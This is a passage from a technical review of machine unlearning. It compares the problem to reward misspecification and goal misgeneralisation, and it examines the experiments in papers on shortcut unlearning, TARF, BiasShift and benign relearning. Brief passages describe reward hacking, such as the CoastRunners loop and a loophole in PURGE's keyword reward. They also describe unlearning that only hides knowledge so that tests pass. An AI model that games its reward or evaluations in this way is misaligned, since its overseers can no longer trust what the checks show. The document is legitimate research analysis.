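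An unlearning algorithm could similarly give extra weight to the group of retain examples on which the model's performance has fallen most relative to the original model. But the adversary can only choose from the situations available to it, and the proof assumes that the reward is right in all of them. Similarly, reweighting the retain set can't add an example about Prince Harry if the curator didn't include one.

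Crossed tests are also needed to find out *which* wrong rule a model follows. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted both "go right" and "go to the end wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to separate the two. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different shortcuts. Likewise, if a model can no longer answer quiz questions about Prince Harry, an auditor has to vary the name and the format separately to see which one matters.

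### Treating the lists as evidence

A stated reward can be informative even if it is wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages crossing grass, without considering the possibility of lava. The reward's value for lava is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava.

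The method starts from a model of the designer. Each route ξ has a vector of features φ(ξ), such as how much of each terrain it crosses, and its reward is w·φ(ξ), where w is a vector of weights. The designer has true weights w\* in mind but writes down proxy weights w̃, thinking of a training environment M̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers are more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in that environment:

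$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\,w^{*}\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big).$$

Here φ̃ is the average feature vector of the routes the robot takes in M̃ when it follows the proxy. The constant β sets how good the designer is at choosing proxies.

Bayes' rule then turns this around to give the probability that the true weights are w:

$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

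P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees the proxy, and Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written. The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whichever proxy the designer writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the numerator and Z̃(w). If the robot's initial beliefs about the weights were independent, its belief about the lava weight does not change.

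Finally, the robot samples several weight vectors from this distribution and chooses a route that does well under the worst of them. Some penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around the lava. In tests on maps with 5% lava, this approach kept robots out of the lava better than taking the reward literally. It also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no feature for lava. It worked less well when the designer's reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

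An unlearning algorithm could treat the two lists in the same way. Let c be a candidate concept, F the forget set, R the retain set and K the pool of texts that the curator looked through. Then

$$P(c\mid F,R,K)\;\propto\;P(F,R\mid c,K)\,P(c).$$

The pool K corresponds to the training environment. If K contained reviews of the Harry Potter films and the curator left them all out of the forget set, the model should probably keep its knowledge of the films. If K contained only the novels, the absence of film reviews from the forget set is no evidence either way. An algorithm that receives only F and R can't distinguish these cases.

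The algorithm could then keep several candidates and ask the requester for the label that best separates them. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 to "the content of the novels", 0.3 to "the whole Potter franchise, including the films" and 0.2 to "everything J. K. Rowling has written". It could ask whether the model should still know who starred in the films. Only the second candidate implies "no", so that answer has a probability of 0.3, and the requester's answer would provide about 0.88 bits of information on average. Asking about Rowling's detective novels, which only the third candidate covers, would provide about 0.72 bits, so the algorithm should ask about the films first.

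Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions of this kind to be important, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed the idea for rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward for each environment and treats each one as an observation of the same true reward. A curator could similarly make separate lists for quiz questions, stories and translations instead of one list that covers everything.

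Some unlearning methods already use information beyond the forget and retain lists. In *Few-shot Unlearning by Model Inversion*, Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2022) start from a few examples of the target and a stated intention, such as protecting privacy or correcting wrong labels. They use the model to approximate its training data, adjust that data to fit the intention, and update the model with it. *RePAIR* (2026) describes a system that detects unlearning requests in a conversation and extracts the prompt and response to forget from the last few turns. Because the requester is present, such a system could also ask which of several concepts they mean.

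The robot's cautious planning is harder to transfer to unlearning. A robot can often go around a doubtful square, but an unlearning algorithm has to either remove a doubtful fact or leave it. If the subject is dangerous, caution might mean removing everything that any likely candidate covers and accepting some over-removal. If the subject is a novel, it might mean removing only what all the candidates share and accepting some under-removal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Their method also needs a reasonable approximation of the true reward among its candidates, just as an unlearning algorithm can't ask about a concept that isn't among its own.

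### What more data cannot settle

Some uncertainty about a reward remains no matter how much data the learner has. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) represents a source of data as a function f of the reward. If the true reward is R\*, a learner with unlimited data from that source can determine only f(R\*). Any other reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R\*) fits the data equally well, so the true reward is only *partially identifiable*.

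This does not always matter. Let g(R) be whatever the learner will use the reward to compute, such as the best policy. The remaining uncertainty is harmless if

$$f(R')=f(R^*)\;\Longrightarrow\;g(R')=g(R^*)\qquad\text{for every }R'.$$

In the Potter example, quiz questions alone don't show whether the target is the books or only quiz questions about them. This difference is harmless if people will only ask the model quiz questions, but the curator needs a different kind of example if someone may ask it to tell the story.

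Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity when each rules out something the other doesn't. For the Potter books, plot passages without names and questions about Prince Harry complement each other in this way.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches an agent behave optimally and infers its reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about that reward. *Representational* unidentifiability doesn't matter, because the candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states differ only in scale and by an added constant. *Experimental* unidentifiability does matter, because the candidate rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment where the learner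 has not observed the agent. If the learner can design the environments freely, a small number of well-chosen ones eliminates the experimental kind.

Two descriptions of exactly the same set of texts differ only in representation, so an unlearning algorithm doesn't have to choose between them. The choice between removing the novels and removing the whole franchise is experimental, meaning that a well-chosen example can settle it. Labels are also more informative than behaviour in one respect. No amount of watching an agent rules out a constant reward, because an agent that is indifferent to everything could behave in any way, whereas one retain example is enough to rule out "forget everything".

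Changing the environment can make a well-fitted reward useless. Suppose that an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and that the data reveal only its average reward, which is 3. The rewards could be 2 for A and 4 for B, or 0 and 6, or any other pair that adds up to 6. If the action always leads to A after deployment, its reward could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. They conclude that many common data sources can't guarantee that a learned reward will transfer to a different environment. Similarly, a concept that fits a curator's quiz questions isn't guaranteed to fit conversations, although the model may still generalise well.

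### Where the comparison breaks down

Ordinary unlearning involves no exploration. The CoastRunners agent found the lagoon by trying different actions, but gradient ascent and NPO adjust a model on fixed texts, usually in a short update, so the model can't search for a loophole and be rewarded for it. The model's mistakes are more likely to come from parameters that the target already shares with other subjects.

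The model also begins with features learned from a huge amount of text. An agent trained from scratch has to discover what a coin is, but a language model may already represent Harry Potter and Prince Harry differently. This can help limit the removal to the intended concept, but it also means that the model can stop showing knowledge without losing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that existing methods often create neurons that suppress the target knowledge but leave it in place. Retraining on part of the forget set can then bring back forgotten facts outside that part. The removal may therefore seem to cover the right knowledge in ordinary tests, but cover less of it after a little further training.

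The consequences differ as well. Langosco and colleagues worry that a capable agent with the wrong goal could use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Forgetting the wrong subject doesn't give a model a wrong goal to pursue. The model may instead lack knowledge that people need or retain knowledge that somebody wanted removed, which can still be serious if that knowledge is dangerous.

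Unlearning does involve exploration when researchers use reinforcement learning for it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) studies a method called PURGE, in which the forget set is a list of names and phrases connected with the target. For the novelist Stephen King, the list includes titles such as *The Shining*. The model generates several answers to each question, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains nothing on the list and 0 otherwise. A penalty for moving far from the original model partly substitutes for a retain loss.

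This reward has a loophole like the one in CoastRunners. An answer that recounts the plot of *The Shining* without using any listed name gets the full reward, and if the model produces one, training will reinforce it. In tests on 20 targets with a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the average score on fill-in-the-blank questions about the targets fell from 0.657 to 0.372. The score measures overlap with a reference answer, so a description that avoided the expected name would tend to count as forgetting. On related knowledge the model should have kept, the fill-in-the-blank score fell from 0.604 to 0.458, though results varied widely between targets.

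Zaradoukas and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with graded ones. One falls exponentially with the number of listed items in the answer, and the other gives more weight to items closely related to the target. With either one, the model reached a similar level of forgetting up to three times faster. But both rewards still count matches with the same list, so an answer that gives the plot of *The Shining* without its names would still get the full exponential reward.

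## Experiments with planted correlations in image classifiers

Possible shortcuts are easier to control in photographs than in text, which has too many features for anyone to list. A researcher can train an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into classes, on photographs in which one feature almost always appears with the class to forget. The researcher then knows both the intended concept and the shortcut, and can test the unlearned model on crossed examples.

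Classifiers are prone to *shortcut learning*, which *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes as relying on superficial correlations in the training data instead of features that would also work elsewhere. If nearly every waterbird in the training photographs has water behind it, the model may learn to identify waterbirds by the water. The paper uses unlearning to remove shortcuts on purpose, such as the link between gender and smiling in photographs of faces. If the goal were to remove the class itself, removing only the shortcut would be a failure.

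### Forgetting waterbirds

In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced the term "shortcut unlearning" for this failure. They used three datasets. Waterbirds links the type of bird to the background, and BAR (Biased Action Recognition) links actions to places. They built the third, Biased NICO++, by pairing each of six animals with a common setting, such as cows with grass and lizards with rock.

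In a *bias-aligned* image, such as a waterbird over water, the shortcut points to the right class. In a *bias-conflicting* image, such as a waterbird over land, it points to the wrong class, so the image is a crossed example that has the concept without the shortcut.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 classifier on each dataset for ten epochs (passes through the data). They then chose one class at random, put all its training images in the forget set, and ran each unlearning method for one epoch. The simplest method, NegGrad, is gradient ascent on the forget set with no retain set.

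On the Waterbirds test images, the model had 23.49% accuracy on the forgotten class after unlearning with NegGrad. Accuracy was 45.18% in one group and 43.37 points lower, or about 2%, in the other. If each group had 166 images, which fits these percentages, the model still recognised 75 images in one group and 3 in the other. The paper reports that bias-aligned images are harder to forget, so the higher figure is presumably theirs. If the forgotten class was waterbirds, as in the paper's running example, the model still recognised nearly half of those over water but almost none of those over land.

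Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model mainly lost the shortcut. Their most direct evidence comes from a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict the background from the model's internal features without changing the model. The probe's accuracy dropped significantly after unlearning, so the features contained less usable information about the background.

### Checking the explanation

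The accuracy figures, however, suggest that the model had lost the ability to recognise the bird and still used the background, since it recognised 45% of waterbirds over water and 2% over land. If it had lost the background but could still recognise the bird, it would have done about equally well on both. The paper's heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, also show that most existing methods left models that still responded to the background.

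The probe tested only for the background, so its result could also mean that unlearning damaged the model's features in general. In that case, a probe for the type of bird would have become less accurate too. Only a comparison of the two probes could show that the model lost the shortcut instead of the class.

Kwon and colleagues also say both that models easily forget bias-conflicting images and that accuracy on these images rises after unlearning. They don't report accuracy by group before unlearning, so their figures don't show how both statements can be true. Accuracy after unlearning was 2% on the Waterbirds test, so if it rose, it started below 2%, which would leave almost nothing to forget. The statements may describe different moments in the process.

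Another possibility is a confusion over signs. The paper infers an improvement from a sharp fall in the "forgetting loss" on these images. But gradient ascent is often written as minimising the negative of the training loss, and if the curve shows that negative loss, a fall means the model is getting worse. This wouldn't explain the rise in accuracy that the paper reports separately, without giving a number.

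The mix of images also needs checking. Kwon and colleagues state that 99.5% of the training images were bias-aligned. On the Waterbirds training images, NegGrad left 34.96% accuracy overall, 36.41% in the higher group and 7.24% in the lower. If *p* is the share of images in the higher group, then

$$34.96 = 36.41\,p + 7.24\,(1-p),$$

which gives *p* = 0.95. The results for every other approximate method on these images give the same share. The Waterbirds forget set therefore seems to have contained about 5% crossed examples, ten times as many as stated.

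Kwon and colleagues describe all three test sets as balanced, with equal numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images. The Waterbirds results fit this description, but the BAR results and most of the NICO++ results fit a mix of 99.5% bias-aligned and 0.5% bias-conflicting images. Overall accuracy on those two datasets therefore barely reflects performance on bias-conflicting images, and the figures for each group are more useful.

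Another weakness of Waterbirds as a test of forgetting is that it has only two classes, so a model that never answers "waterbird" must answer "landbird". The retrained model, which was trained on only one class, scores 100% on that class and 0% on the forgotten one. A program that gave the same answer for every picture would get the same scores. A perfect score could therefore come from a model that no longer recognises waterbirds or from one that still recognises them perfectly but labels them all "landbird".

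However, the uneven forgetting also occurs with more than two classes. On Biased NICO++, which has six classes, NegGrad left about 28% accuracy in one group and 8% in the other. The paper therefore gives good evidence that forgetting can depend on the background, but much weaker evidence that the model forgot the background instead of the class.

After NegGrad, the model still recognised more than a third of the images in its Waterbirds forget set, so its behaviour didn't fit even the one list NegGrad used. This is not quite the underdetermination of the Potter example, where several rules fit both lists perfectly. One epoch of small steps may have been too little, and a longer run might have removed both groups.

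### CUPID

The proposed remedy, CUPID (Causal Unlearning via Pathway Identification and Disentanglement), is designed to find the images and parameters more closely tied to the class than to the shortcut. It requires no background labels and, like NegGrad, uses no retain set.

CUPID first sorts the forget set by *sharpness*, the amount by which the loss L on an image x rises when the parameters θ move a small distance η in the worst direction:

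$$\omega(x)=L\!\left(\theta+\eta\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta,x)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta,x)\rVert},\,x\right)-L(\theta,x).$$

Kwon and colleagues found that bias-aligned images cluster near zero sharpness, while bias-conflicting images spread to much higher values. CUPID uses the sharpest 5% of images as a stand-in for those the model recognises by the class itself. With η set to 0.001, the sharpness ω(x) is roughly η times the length of the gradient, so the sharpest images are mostly those the model fits badly.

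Next, CUPID scores each parameter by half its squared value times the average curvature of the loss over the sharp images. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the parameter were set to zero. The higher-scoring half of the parameters form the "causal pathway" and the rest form the "bias pathway".

Finally, CUPID splits the average gradient over the whole forget set, $g_f$, into two parts. One part, $g_{\text{proj}}$, points along $g_{\text{causal}}$, the average gradient over the sharp images, and the other is whatever remains:

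$$g_{\text{proj}}=\frac{g_f\cdot g_{\text{causal}}}{\lVert g_{\text{causal}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{causal}},\qquad g_{\text{bias}}=g_f-g_{\text{proj}}.$$

It then does gradient ascent with $g_{\text{proj}}$ on the causal pathway and $g_{\text{bias}}$ on the bias pathway. It also multiplies the causal update by sharpness, so sharper images have more influence on it.

The table gives the remaining accuracy on the forgotten class in the test sets, with the higher and lower group accuracies in brackets. DELETE is a recent method that trains the model to diverge from the original on the forget set.

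| Dataset | NegGrad | DELETE | CUPID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 23.49% (45.18, 1.81) | 8.73% (17.47, 0.00) | 6.02% (12.05, 0.00) |
| BAR | 30.26% (30.35, 12.30) | 34.38% (34.51, 9.11) | 3.75% (3.76, 0.88) |
| Biased NICO++ | 28.00% (28.09, 8.34) | 22.95% (23.04, 4.32) | 8.34% (13.35, 0.95) |

CUPID left the lowest accuracy on the forgotten class in all three datasets. Its overall figure for NICO++ is weighted differently from the other methods' figures. With their weighting it would be about 13.3%, which is still the lowest. CUPID's advantage on Waterbirds is small. If each group has 166 images, the model still recognised 20 images in the group with higher accuracy after CUPID, and 29 after DELETE. The advantage on BAR is large, but CUPID also reduced accuracy on the other classes the most, to 88.19%, compared with 90.60% for NegGrad and 93.84% for the retrained model.

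In an ablation, a test that adds or removes parts of a method, Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy on the Waterbirds forget set. It fell from 34.96% with NegGrad to 20.38% with the sorting step, 14.56% with parameter selection as well, and 6.91% with the full method. The two middle rows contain an error, because their highest group accuracy is below their overall accuracy, which is an average of the group accuracies. In a separate ablation on the test images, removing only the sharpness weighting raised the remaining accuracy from 6.02% to 17.77%, so much of the benefit depends on giving sharp images extra weight.

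It is less clear that these images represent the class without the shortcut. If only 0.5% of a forget set is bias-conflicting, at least nine tenths of its sharpest 5% must be bias-aligned images that are hard for the model. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting is impure, but report that 5% worked better than a smaller, purer selection. They suggest that the easier images make the gradient more stable. CUPID may therefore work partly because it concentrates on hard images of any kind.

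A curator who knows the shortcut could add more crossed examples. Langosco and colleagues varied the share of such examples for the coin in CoinRun, but Kwon and colleagues didn't vary it within a dataset, so their results don't show how many a curator would need.

### Boys and girls, or people

Even with a perfect unlearning method, the forget set may cover only part of what the requester meant. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 *superclasses* of five. One superclass, "people", consists of babies, boys, girls, men and women.

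The forget set always consisted of the photographs of boys and girls. The researchers varied whether the request was to remove boys and girls or all people, and whether the original ResNet-18 model had learned to output the 100 classes or only the 20 superclasses. For each request, they trained a reference model without any photographs of the intended concept. The table gives accuracy on that concept after unlearning. Fine-tuning here means further training on everything outside the forget set.

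| Model's outputs | Intended concept | Retrained model | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | boys and girls | 0% | 0.67% | 1.33% |
| 100 classes | all people | 0% | 58.18% | 21.38% |
| 20 superclasses | boys and girls | 88.22% | 92.67% | 6.78% |
| 20 superclasses | all people | 0% | 82.62% | 6.00% |

The first two rows judge the same model from each method by different standards. Because the five classes are equally large, accuracy on the three unlisted classes can be calculated from these figures. After fine-tuning, the model still recognised about 96% of babies, men and women. This was what the lists specified, since photographs of these people were among the retain examples. After gradient ascent, which used only the forget set, accuracy on these classes was about 35%, so forgetting had spread well beyond that set.

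Whether this spread was a fault depends on the request. Zhu and colleagues score each method by its average difference from the retrained model on four measures, including accuracy on the retained classes. Fine-tuning was closer to the retrained model if the target was boys and girls (a difference of 1.47 points, compared with 3.01 for gradient ascent), but gradient ascent was closer if the target was all people (8.86 points, compared with 28.54 for fine-tuning). The lists and the models were identical in both cases, so no one could tell from them alone which method had done better.

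The labels that the original model had learned also affected how far forgetting spread. In the model with 20 superclasses, boys and babies share the output "people". Gradient ascent on boys and girls reduced accuracy on the other three classes in "people" to about 5%, which is severe over-removal for a request to forget only boys and girls. The same list had removed only part of "people" from the other model. The retrained model still labelled 88.22% of boys and girls correctly as people, because it had learned to recognise people from the other three classes.

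Zhu and colleagues explain the spread by distance. The closer two groups of images are in the model's internal features, the more their losses change together during gradient ascent. Their method, TARget-aware Forgetting (TARF), uses this to look for unlisted parts of the concept:

1. It runs gradient ascent on the listed images and notes which other classes change most.
2. It removes those classes from the retain set, then trains on the remaining retain examples while it continues gradient ascent on the forget set.
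3. It stops the gradient ascent and trains only on the selected retain examples, to bring the model closer to a retrained one.

In one variation, the researchers listed a single class but wanted the model to forget its whole superclass. Accuracy on the target was 49.47% after gradient ascent and 0% after TARF. TARF's accuracy on the retained classes was 96.22%, close to the retrained model's 97.85%. In another variation, the target was a group of seven similar classes. Gradient ascent left 38.03% accuracy on the target when two of the classes were listed and 32.24% when three were, while TARF left 0% in both cases. In the slides for the paper's 2026 conference presentation, Zhu and colleagues report that TARF matched or outperformed the other methods across the four settings.

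TARF uses information that the lists don't contain. When the model outputs 100 classes and the target is all people, the researchers supply the number of further classes that belong to the target. They also use different settings when the target is narrower than the model's outputs. If someone listed boys and girls but wanted to remove *children*, they would have to specify that exactly one class is missing, and TARF would then select whichever class changed most. That could be babies, but it could also be women if the model's features for girls and women are closer. TARF can find images that the model treats as similar, but a person still has to decide how similar an image must be for the request to cover it.

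### Forgetting by changing one number

In all these experiments, low accuracy on a class counts as forgetting. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, show how little a model has to change to achieve it. The last layer of a typical classifier gives each class *k* a score

$$z_k(x)=w_k\cdot\phi(x)+b_k,$$

where φ(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers compute for image x, $w_k$ is a list of weights, and $b_k$ is a constant called the *bias*. The model chooses the class with the highest score. This bias is just a number and has nothing to do with biased data.

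Zheng and colleagues changed only the bias of the class to forget, subtracting a large constant from it. They call this BiasShift and offer it as a diagnostic, not as a method for real use. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, subtracting 15 reduced a ResNet-18 model's accuracy on the forgotten class from 93.20% to 0%. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, from 95.53% to 96.14%, because the model no longer mistook their images for the forgotten class. The change took 0.018 seconds, while retraining took about 33 minutes. BiasShift worked equally well on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

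BiasShift leaves the model's features unchanged, and adding 15 back would restore its original behaviour, yet by the usual measures it is a nearly perfect unlearning method. Zheng and colleagues also call this change a shortcut, but here the shortcut is an easy way to satisfy the test rather than a feature of the photographs that correlates with the class.

Ordinary training also lowers the bias of a missing class. Under the standard training loss, the gradient for $b_k$ is

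$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k}=p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y],$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability for class *k*, y is the right answer, and the last term is 1 if *k* = y and 0 otherwise. If no training image belongs to the class, the gradient is always positive, and each step of plain gradient descent lowers the bias a little. This happens in retraining as well, so a lower bias does not by itself show that a model is only hiding the class.

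Zheng and colleagues score how much each method shifts the bias with a coefficient of 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the difference between the average bias of the forgotten classes and that of the retained ones. Solving for *d* from the CIFAR-10 scores for one forgotten class gives about 0.03 for the original model, 0.07 after fine-tuning and 0.16 after retraining. SCRUB, which trains the model to disagree with the original on the forget set, reaches 0.64, and BiasShift reaches 15. The experiment therefore shows that a model can pass the test through the bias alone, but existing methods shift the bias far less than BiasShift does, and most of their effect probably comes from other parameters.

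The paper's two remedies keep the biases of forgotten classes close to those of the other classes. One adds a penalty whenever a forgotten class's bias falls below a set minimum. With this penalty, accuracy was 0% on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and 95.89% on the rest, and no conspicuous bias revealed which class had been forgotten. But both remedies freeze the earlier layers and change only the last one, so they too leave every feature φ(x) intact. An auditor who checked only accuracy and biases would miss these surviving features. Tests that try to restore a lost association, such as the *Association Restoration Test* (2026), are meant to detect this kind of remaining information.

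### From photographs to text

An average score can hide a group that a language model hasn't forgotten, just as it can for a classifier, but the sizes of the effects are unlikely to transfer. Kwon and colleagues planted the correlation in the original training data, so their model had little opportunity to learn about waterbirds apart from water. A large language model has usually been trained on novels, reviews, jokes and school essays about Harry Potter. If every forget example is a quiz question, the correlation between Potter and quizzes exists mainly in the forget set. The closest equivalent with images would be to train a classifier on waterbirds over land and water equally, then try to remove waterbirds using only photographs taken over water. Zhu and colleagues come nearer to this, since their forget set is narrower than the concept, but they vary the classes in it rather than the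 backgrounds.

A language model also has no output labelled "Harry Potter" whose score an engineer could lower, because its last layer scores tokens rather than subjects. It is therefore clear what it means for a classifier to forget a class, but not what it means for a language model to forget a subject. Kwon and colleagues leave for future work abstract concepts that are entangled with other knowledge.

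Researchers could still plant correlations in text, for example by using the TOFU benchmark's invented authors. They could fine-tune a model on facts about these authors, writing nearly all the facts about the authors to be forgotten as quiz questions and nearly all the facts about the others as prose, with a few exceptions on each side. After unlearning, testing the model on both groups in both formats would show whether it had lost its knowledge of the authors, its ability to handle the quiz format, or some of each. Researchers could then fine-tune a second model with the formats evenly mixed and give it the same forget set, still mostly quiz questions, to learn whether the problem came from the original training or from the forget set.

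## Experiments that reword, reformat or translate the examples

The TOFU benchmark contains an accidental correlation between subject and format. Its questions about authors' names tend to give a birthplace and birth date, then ask for the author's full name. A model trained to forget some of these authors could therefore lose the ability to answer questions in this form instead of forgetting the names.

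When an unlearned model fails a question from the forget examples but answers a reworded version, part of the intended concept has survived. The unlearning may have removed the wrong concept, such as "questions worded like this", or it may have suppressed the right concept so weakly that an unfamiliar wording still brings out the answer. The curator needs to know which happened, because the first problem calls for more varied examples, while more training on the same examples might fix the second.

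If the suppression is merely weak, further unlearning on the same examples should lower the model's scores under every wording. If the model has instead lost the ability to answer a certain form of question, it should also do badly on questions of that form about people it was supposed to remember.

### Names that came back

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied question form by training models again after unlearning. They started with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all 200 TOFU authors and made it forget 10 of them, using gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on harmless data and checked whether it could again give the forgotten authors' full names. Further training of this kind is also a general way to audit a model, but here it served to compare two sets of data:

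- The *same-author set* contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as their genres and awards.
- The *same-form set* contained name questions about authors the model was meant to keep.

To measure how alike two questions are in wording, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, $d_{\text{Lev}}$, and divided by the length of the longer one:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

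The average similarity to the forgotten name questions was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-author set. The table shows how many of the forgotten names came back in one set of runs, counting only answers that contained the exact full name.

| Training steps after unlearning | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same form |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
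| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The rates move in steps of ten points, which suggests that there were only about ten target questions. If so, the difference between 70% and 80% is a single name, but the two sets differ by far more than that. This difference appeared with all three unlearning methods. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, yet same-form training restored them completely.

Yoon and colleagues also gave both sets to a model retrained without any data on the forgotten authors. It produced none of the names at any point, so the names that came back must have still been stored in the unlearned model.

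The same-author set even included the names. One of its pairs states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but the name is in the question and the birthplace is in the answer, the reverse of the target question. The same-form set shared more than wording with the target questions, because it also trained the model to find a name from details of a birth. The paper's term for what drives the recovery, "syntactic similarity", may therefore be too narrow.

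A second experiment used Harry Potter, which a Llama 2 model had learned about in its original training. The researchers used gradient ascent on fan chat and trivia to make the model unlearn this material, then chose ten short target questions, such as when Harry's birthday is. They next trained the model either on paragraphs about the Potter characters or on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as when Frodo Baggins's birthday is. Training on the paragraphs had little effect, even though they fully or partly answered five of the target questions. After training on the trivia, which answered none of the target questions, the model sometimes scored as well as or better than it had before unlearning.

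Scores above the original level suggest that the model did more than recover lost facts. This version of Llama 2 had no training in following instructions, so the trivia may also have taught it how to answer short questions. The TOFU experiment is stronger evidence because the model had to produce a specific invented name.

The third experiment tested whether the new training data must resemble the forgotten text or whether resembling the test questions is enough. The forgotten text was part of a review article about two enzymes, ACE and ACE2. Yoon and colleagues took sentences from it and replaced the words that answered the test questions with nonsense, so that the enzymes became "caravans" belonging to a family of "stalactites". About 24 steps of training on these sentences almost fully restored the forgotten facts. Training on nonsense questions in the same format as the test had a much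 weaker effect. However, the altered sentences still mentioned ACE, so they shared part of the forgotten text's topic as well as its form.

These findings cast doubt on the conclusion of an earlier benchmark, BLUR, that recovery depends mainly on how close the new data are to the forgotten topic. BLUR trained for one pass through datasets of different sizes, so some models received more updates than others. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of training steps on every dataset and took the best result, most of the advantage of on-topic data disappeared. In the Potter test, even training on the Latin filler text *Lorem ipsum* brought back about as much forgotten knowledge as training on paragraphs about Harry Potter.

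They attribute this to wording, since the filler was about as similar to the target as the Potter paragraphs were (0.18 and 0.19). But both figures are low, and almost any further training may have weakened the suppression. That would suggest the suppression was weak, not that it targeted the wrong concept.

### Supplying the start of the answer

The best evidence for a wrong concept comes from a test with no further training. A typical TOFU answer begins with a frame, "The full name of the fictitious author born in", repeats the place and date from the question, and ends with the name. The log-probability that gradient ascent pushes down is a sum over both parts:

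$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{frame}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;+\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{name}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the answer. The frame alone can make the sum very low. Many answers have similar frames, so their updates reinforce one another, while each name appears in only a few examples. Yoon and colleagues found that during unlearning, the average loss rose faster on the frame than on the name.

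They then added the frame to the question themselves, leaving the model to supply only the name. The frame repeats details already in the question, so it gives no hint. The unlearned model gave the right name for about 90% of the questions, well above its rate without the frame. The leak persisted through all the unlearning steps they tested.

Unlearning had therefore suppressed the form of the answer and kept the name. This is shortcut unlearning, with the form as the shortcut. More unlearning steps on the same examples made the model fail the plain questions more often but had little effect on the names. If unlearning had weakly suppressed the names, the extra steps should have suppressed them further.

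### Paraphrasing the forget set

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues propose varying the questions before unlearning. They had GPT-4o rewrite each name question in several ways, then discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too much alike. In one new question, the speaker mentions that a writer with expertise in geology was born in Karachi on a certain day, and asks whether the listener happens to know their name. The rewriting lowered the average similarity between the forget questions and the same-form set from 0.45 to 0.22.

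After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased set, same-form training no longer brought back any names. Supplying the frame produced 30% of the names at step 25 and none at later checkpoints. Paraphrases from a smaller open model, Llama 3 8B, worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's.

The examples that Yoon and colleagues print pair new questions with the original answers, so the answers still share the same frames. They argue that a fixed question pattern and a fixed answer pattern reinforce each other, and that breaking one is enough. The loss figures fit this explanation, because with paraphrased questions the losses on the frame and the name became about equal.

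Paraphrasing also reduced the damage to other knowledge. The table gives the average of three TOFU measures: word overlap with the correct answer, the probability of the correct answer, and how that probability compares with the probabilities of wrong answers.

| Knowledge to keep | Original forget set | Paraphrased forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Real authors | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| General world facts | 0.61 | 0.61 |
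| Retained TOFU authors | 0.16 | 0.31 |

With paraphrases, word overlap on the retained TOFU authors rose from 0.10 to 0.41, as would be expected if the original forget set had removed the TOFU style of answering for every author. But forgetting also took fewer steps with paraphrases, and fewer steps of gradient ascent do less damage of every kind. A proper crossed test would score name questions about retained authors separately, which the average doesn't do. Paraphrasing also didn't make gradient ascent safe, since the average probability of a correct answer about a retained author was still only 0.06.

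### Scoring a fact by its worst wording

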